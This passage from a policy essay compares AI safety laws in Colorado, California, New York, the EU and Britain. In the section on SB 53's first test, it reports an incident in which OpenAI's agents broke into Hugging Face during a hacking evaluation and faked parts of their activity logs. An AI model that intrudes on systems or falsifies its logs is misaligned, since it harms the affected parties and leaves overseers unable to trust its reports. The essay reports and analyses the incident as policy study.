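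Four days after that order, legislators introduced a replacement. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Under the law, companies must tell people when AI plays a significant part in an important decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

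Legislators had been working on revisions since 2024, so the lawsuit was probably not the main reason for the change. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). But the suit and the June deadline made it harder to put off a decision again.

Concern about AI became law in Colorado in 2024, but IAPP describes the statute as "never implemented". Its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for more time, at least 12 months after the state publishes its final rules. In its draft rules, Colorado kept the January date and promised to concentrate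 on "egregious and intentional violations".

### The first test of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its first serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state emergency services official told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local.

Under the law, loss of control over a frontier model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The September 2025 amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm. This late drafting change, which few voters can have noticed, probably helped to keep the first major AI break-in outside the law. That outcome is close to what Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict.

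One category does not require an injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, and in late August, after the official had spoken, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A regulator could still reasonably decide that the episode did not make a catastrophe more likely, since the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

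Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group which sponsored the bill when the group had a different name, says the bill could have led to mandatory audits and better precautions. Neither is neutral, and an auditor might have missed a software flaw that OpenAI had not found. Their argument about access is more persuasive, because a developer has less control over an audit that the law requires. OpenAI let METR and another research group examine only 18 days of activity and got them to agree not to assess its safeguards.

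Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the break-in. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". More information should come in January 2027, when the emergency services office must give legislators its first summary of incidents and another agency must recommend whether to change which companies the law covers.

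*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and wants the state to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Since the break-in, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have also called for a stronger SB 53. New York's law has even less of a record because its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki. Skadden warned that the Justice Department might challenge that law too.

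### What made the difference in California

One-party control helps explain why both of Wiener's bills reached the governor. California's legislature has no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote rule, so Democrats could pass the bills without Republican votes. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures, which suggests that unified control makes an AI safety law easier to pass. But Democrats controlled California's government in both years, so party control can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the other bill.

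Public support doesn't explain the difference either. Polls that described SB 1047 neutrally or favourably found that most Californians already supported it in 2024, and there is little sign that AI safety decided many votes in either year. Public support may have made Newsom more willing to sign a bill, but it did not determine what the law contained.

Expert advice is a more plausible cause, because Newsom had asked for a firmer basis in evidence and then received a report from experts he chose. Much of SB 53 follows that report, but the law departs from it on two important points. The experts stressed independent evaluation, and the final bill dropped the audits. They also warned against using features such as revenue to decide which developers to cover, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The final bill nevertheless uses a $500 million revenue threshold. The business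 groups quoted the experts' warning about revenue in their letter, so they were not simply asking for the rules to cover fewer companies.

The revenue threshold is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto message. He objected that SB 1047 did not cover smaller models, but SB 53 does not cover them either, and its main duties apply to an even narrower group of companies. Newsom could fairly answer that a poorly chosen threshold does less damage in a law about disclosure than in one that can stop a release. But that answer implies that how much the bill required of companies mattered more than which models it covered.

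Newsom's choice of experts may also have shaped the advice. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, although the group consulted Bengio, who supported the bill, on a draft. Some of the people involved have since moved into related jobs, as Haas's theory of expert communities would predict. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works for the state office that receives incident reports, and Cuéllar works at Anthropic.

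Industry lobbied less hard against SB 53 than against SB 1047, mainly because SB 53 was a weaker bill. Several trade groups that had fought SB 1047 asked for changes to SB 53 instead, and Anthropic moved from lukewarm approval to an endorsement. Because Wiener had already removed the duties they disliked most, it is impossible to tell how much their softer position influenced Newsom and how much it reflected a less demanding law.

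In New York, Hochul did not set up an expert group like California's before negotiating, but she too signed only after legislators agreed to replace limits on releasing models with disclosure requirements. The smaller demands on developers, rather than the expert report, are therefore the most likely explanation for both signatures. But New York is not an independent case, because Hochul was working from California's text.

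The comparison within California is also imperfect because federal policy had changed. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Joe Biden's executive order on AI was still in force and a federal institute was writing safety guidance. By September 2025, Donald Trump had revoked the order and the Senate had refused to block state AI laws. Newsom had said in 2024 that a lack of federal action would strengthen the case for a state law, so he might have been more open to SB 1047 a year later.

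### Whether a weaker law counts

Insiders who wanted at least some binding rule got one, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which makes a voluntary pledge enforceable. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

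Insiders who wanted the state to stop dangerous releases did not get their way. SB 53 kept versions of SB 1047's incident reports, whistleblower protections, written safety plans and public computing cluster, but dropped its ban on risky releases. A researcher using Gilens and Page's method could count California as a success if the poll asked about "rules for AI safety", but as a failure if it asked about mandatory testing before release.

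A modest law can also lead to a stronger one. Illinois added audits to the model that California and New York had established, and the August 2026 Fortune opinion article argues that the state laws increasingly act as a national standard. But a modest law can also reduce pressure for further regulation. After the OpenAI break-in, Mission Local asked Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047, and the office replied that he had signed SB 53.

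## Binding AI rules in the European Union and Britain

The European Union has a much broader AI law than any US state, but in July 2026 it postponed a large part of that law six days before it was due to apply. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto and won a large majority, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them.

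### From an expert group to a bill

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups to advise it on AI. The group published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that industry representatives had pressed the group to drop the "red lines" he had helped to draft, including ones against state scoring of citizens and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

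The EU's binding AI rules came from a promise by Ursula von der Leyen. In July 2019, when she needed the European Parliament's approval to become Commission president, she pledged to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission published only a discussion paper in that time, and its bill followed in April 2021. The bill banned a few uses of AI, including social scoring by public authorities, but did not ban uncontrollable AI. It also set requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

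Normally only the Commission can propose an EU law. This is the main difference from Congress, where any member can introduce a bill and party leaders can ignore nearly all of them. The EU therefore has far fewer bills, and each has officials working full-time to get it passed. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, then amend the text and must agree on a final version. Most proposals eventually become law, and an election does not cancel pending ones.

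But the EU has veto points too. A bill usually needs the votes of 15 governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI sue for damages, but in February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Bills are clearly easier to get considered in Brussels than in Washington, though they may not be easier to pass.

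### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission wrote its bill around specific uses of AI, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A model that could both write a poem and screen job applicants did not fit into any one risk category. Parliament and the Council therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline updated in October 2026.

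Companies disagreed about who should bear the duties. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, then its main model, was not itself high-risk, according to a document obtained by TIME. On that view, most of the duties would fall on a company that used the model for something risky, such as hiring. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted developers to bear more of the duties because its members could not check a model someone else had built. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Renault, warned that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness.

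Industry had far more access than its critics. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. The count doesn't show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

The most serious challenge came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were start-ups that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who owned shares in the company and had been France's digital minister until 2022.

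The three countries contain about 47% of the EU's population, more than the 35% needed to block a bill in the Council, but blocking also requires at least four governments, so they needed one more. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

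France, Germany and Italy failed to keep the rules voluntary, but the heaviest duties apply to only a few companies. In February 2024 Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, which weakened the argument that lighter rules would help Europe compete with large American companies. Parliament approved the AI Act the next month by 523 votes to 46. The Council, including France, Germany and Italy, approved it unanimously in May.

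### A voluntary code for a binding law

The Act leaves many details open. Developers must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, for example, but the Act does not specify which tests would be enough. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote a code of practice to fill these gaps. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began.

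OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, but must show their compliance another way. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the models' developers since August 2026.

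The code has a weaker legal status than a "harmonised standard", a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the Act, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard. Following the code does not create that presumption, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

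### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The official reason for delaying the rules on high-risk systems was that the standards for these systems were late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In November the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a bill amending several laws at once, which would postpone the high-risk rules.

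Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026, according to the German law firm Heuking (2026). The amending regulation is dated 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. It took effect three days later.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
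| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Defenders of the delay have a good practical argument. A company that sells hiring software has to make it suitably accurate and test it for bias, and without a standard it has to guess what a regulator will accept. If it guesses wrong, it may pay for the same work twice or face a fine. Large companies can hire lawyers to reduce that risk, while small ones may withdraw the product. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says businesses were worried about the August 2026 date because they lacked standards and technical guidelines. Some national governments had not set up their regulators either.

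The Commission faced other pressure besides the standards. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but the Commission proposed a pause four months later.

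The rules for general-purpose models also suggest that missing standards did not have to cause a delay. Those rules started on time without any standards because the code of practice served as a substitute. But a code for a few AI developers is much easier to write than one for every employer, bank and hospital that uses a high-risk system, so the Commission could not simply have repeated the approach.

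Critics faulted the omnibus both for weakening protections and for changing too little. Over 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package, which also proposed changes to privacy law, as a rollback of people's digital rights. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same excessive rules in 2027.

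The omnibus added two banned uses of AI, which took effect on 2 December 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. It was therefore not a repeal, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. The omnibus also kept the rules that matter most to insiders mainly worried about frontier AI.

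### Britain's promise

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. The government's first legislative programme that month mentioned the idea but listed no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come within a year.

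In February 2025, the Guardian reported that British ministers had postponed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. By June they expected to wait at least another year, and Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026 and promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

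Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in British AI policy. The government has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, and companies don't have to report serious incidents. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Labour.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new law on frontier AI and a legal duty to test models independently before release. Reynolds's main reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

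### What more than 100 parliamentarians signed

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has collected British politicians' signatures for its *Campaign Statement* since late 2024. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders want reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It praises specialised AI and warns that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It says Britain can get the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

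The signatories include the former defence secretary Lord Browne, the former Labour minister Anneliese Dodds and the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale. Viscount Camrose also signed, though he was AI minister in the last Conservative government, which had decided against a general AI law. Insiders may find it easier to ask for binding rules once they have left office.

By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by supporters with ties to the group. Of these, 32 came from members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who can't vote on a bill in Westminster. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the House of Lords, so only about 7% of MPs had signed.

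The statement committed its signatories to very little. Its first sentence describes other people's opinions, and its fourth doesn't specify which models a law would cover, who would enforce it or when it should pass. A Labour MP could sign and still vote with the government against every AI amendment. Signatories also asked ministers to keep a promise Labour had already made, which probably made the statement easier for the party's MPs to support.

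Fewer MPs put their names to legal text. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs sponsored it. Others might have voted for it, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

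Earlier campaigns show that signatures can matter when there are enough of them. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion calling for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. lgonza notes that signing such a motion is also a low commitment, but 412 MPs were a clear majority of the Commons, so the government could see that a bill would pass easily and that refusing one might be embarrassing.

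### Why a large majority was not enough

In Britain, a government with a Commons majority can pass almost any bill it wants. It controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and no president can veto the result. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but by convention it doesn't block a bill that carries out a manifesto promise. If veto points were the main reason AI laws fail, Britain should have had an AI law by 2025.

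Tsebelis's theory partly explains this, because Britain has one important veto player, the government, and it no longer wanted to act. But the theory leaves open the important question of why ministers changed their minds. The British case also shows a disadvantage of having few veto points. British backbenchers have almost no way to pass a bill that ministers oppose, whereas a majority of the US House can force a vote by signing a petition.

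In the same sentence of its manifesto, Labour also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament made this a crime in June 2025. The government, its majority and the rules of Parliament were the same for both promises. But the deepfake law mainly threatens individuals whom hardly anyone wants to defend, whereas binding rules on AI companies would restrict a few American firms whose products the government wants.

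**Relations with Washington** are the explanation that best fits the timing, since the delays began soon after Trump took office. Ministers now give a closely related reason. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, and its AI Security Institute, which employs more than 100 technical specialists, can test American models before release only because the companies let it. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access". The committee drew the opposite conclusion from this dependence, because a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever the institute becomes inconvenient.

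The figures suggest that regulation has a fairly small effect on access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain has these delays without an AI law, and the EU's rate is only four percentage points higher, some of which may come from European privacy and competition law. But an average is weak evidence about the most capable models, which matter most for defending against cyberattacks, and a company would lose less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU, a market of 450 million people.

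Hopes of investment probably mattered too. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. Three months later Washington suspended a technology agreement with Britain over trade disputes, so avoiding an AI law did not guarantee good relations. None of this shows that the companies would have cancelled their plans if Parliament had required safety tests.

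The companies also had many chances to make their case to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

A dispute over copyright explains some of the delay to a British AI bill in 2025. The Lords held up a data bill for weeks by voting repeatedly to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on. Any AI bill would have given peers another chance to add the same requirement. Baroness Kidron, who led the push for disclosure, also signed ControlAI's statement.

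By October 2026 Narayan was arguing against legislation on the grounds that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, called this an overstatement. Owners of copied material can sue a developer, but training on it is unlikely to be a crime. The claim is also a weak argument against safety rules, because copyright law does not address whether a model is dangerous, and a model trained in California can still be sold to British customers.

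**Low salience** meant that ministers risked little by breaking the promise. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72% of people in Britain said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, but that doesn't show that any of them would change their vote. Low salience can explain why ministers felt free to wait, but not why they wanted to.

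### Powers through another bill

Britain may still get some binding rules on AI without passing an AI law. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as energy and health care. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith, who opposes the amendment, reads it much more broadly. On that reading, if a power company used an American model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties.

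According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later. Much would depend on later regulations, which ministers have promised to discuss with industry. Even on Smith's reading, the powers would protect essential services rather than create the general rules in Labour's manifesto. But the amendment is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim that no country can act alone.

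It also shows how quickly a government with a majority can act when it wants to. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were considering changes, and they had a text a week later. Smith complained that members would have only one real chance to examine it.

### Who has to act after a law passes

The EU took 39 months to turn its AI bill into a published law and only eight to postpone part of it. It did so even though status quo bias should have made postponement harder, since the high-risk rules would have started automatically if nobody had acted. Veto points protect a law only if someone who holds one wants to keep the law, and by mid-2026 the Commission, Parliament and the Council all accepted a delay, as legislators and the governor in Colorado had.

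Passing the EU law still made its rules harder to delay. To postpone the high-risk rules, EU institutions had to publish a proposal, defend it and vote before a fixed date, and opponents used that time to campaign against the delay. British ministers left their bill out of the timetable without asking Parliament to vote on the decision.

The Act's history also suggests that a law is easier to keep in force when it covers few companies and the instructions for complying with it are ready on time. The high-risk rules cover many thousands of organisations and depend on standards that other bodies must write. The first of these came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. If the rest are not ready by December 2027, companies will have the same argument for another delay.
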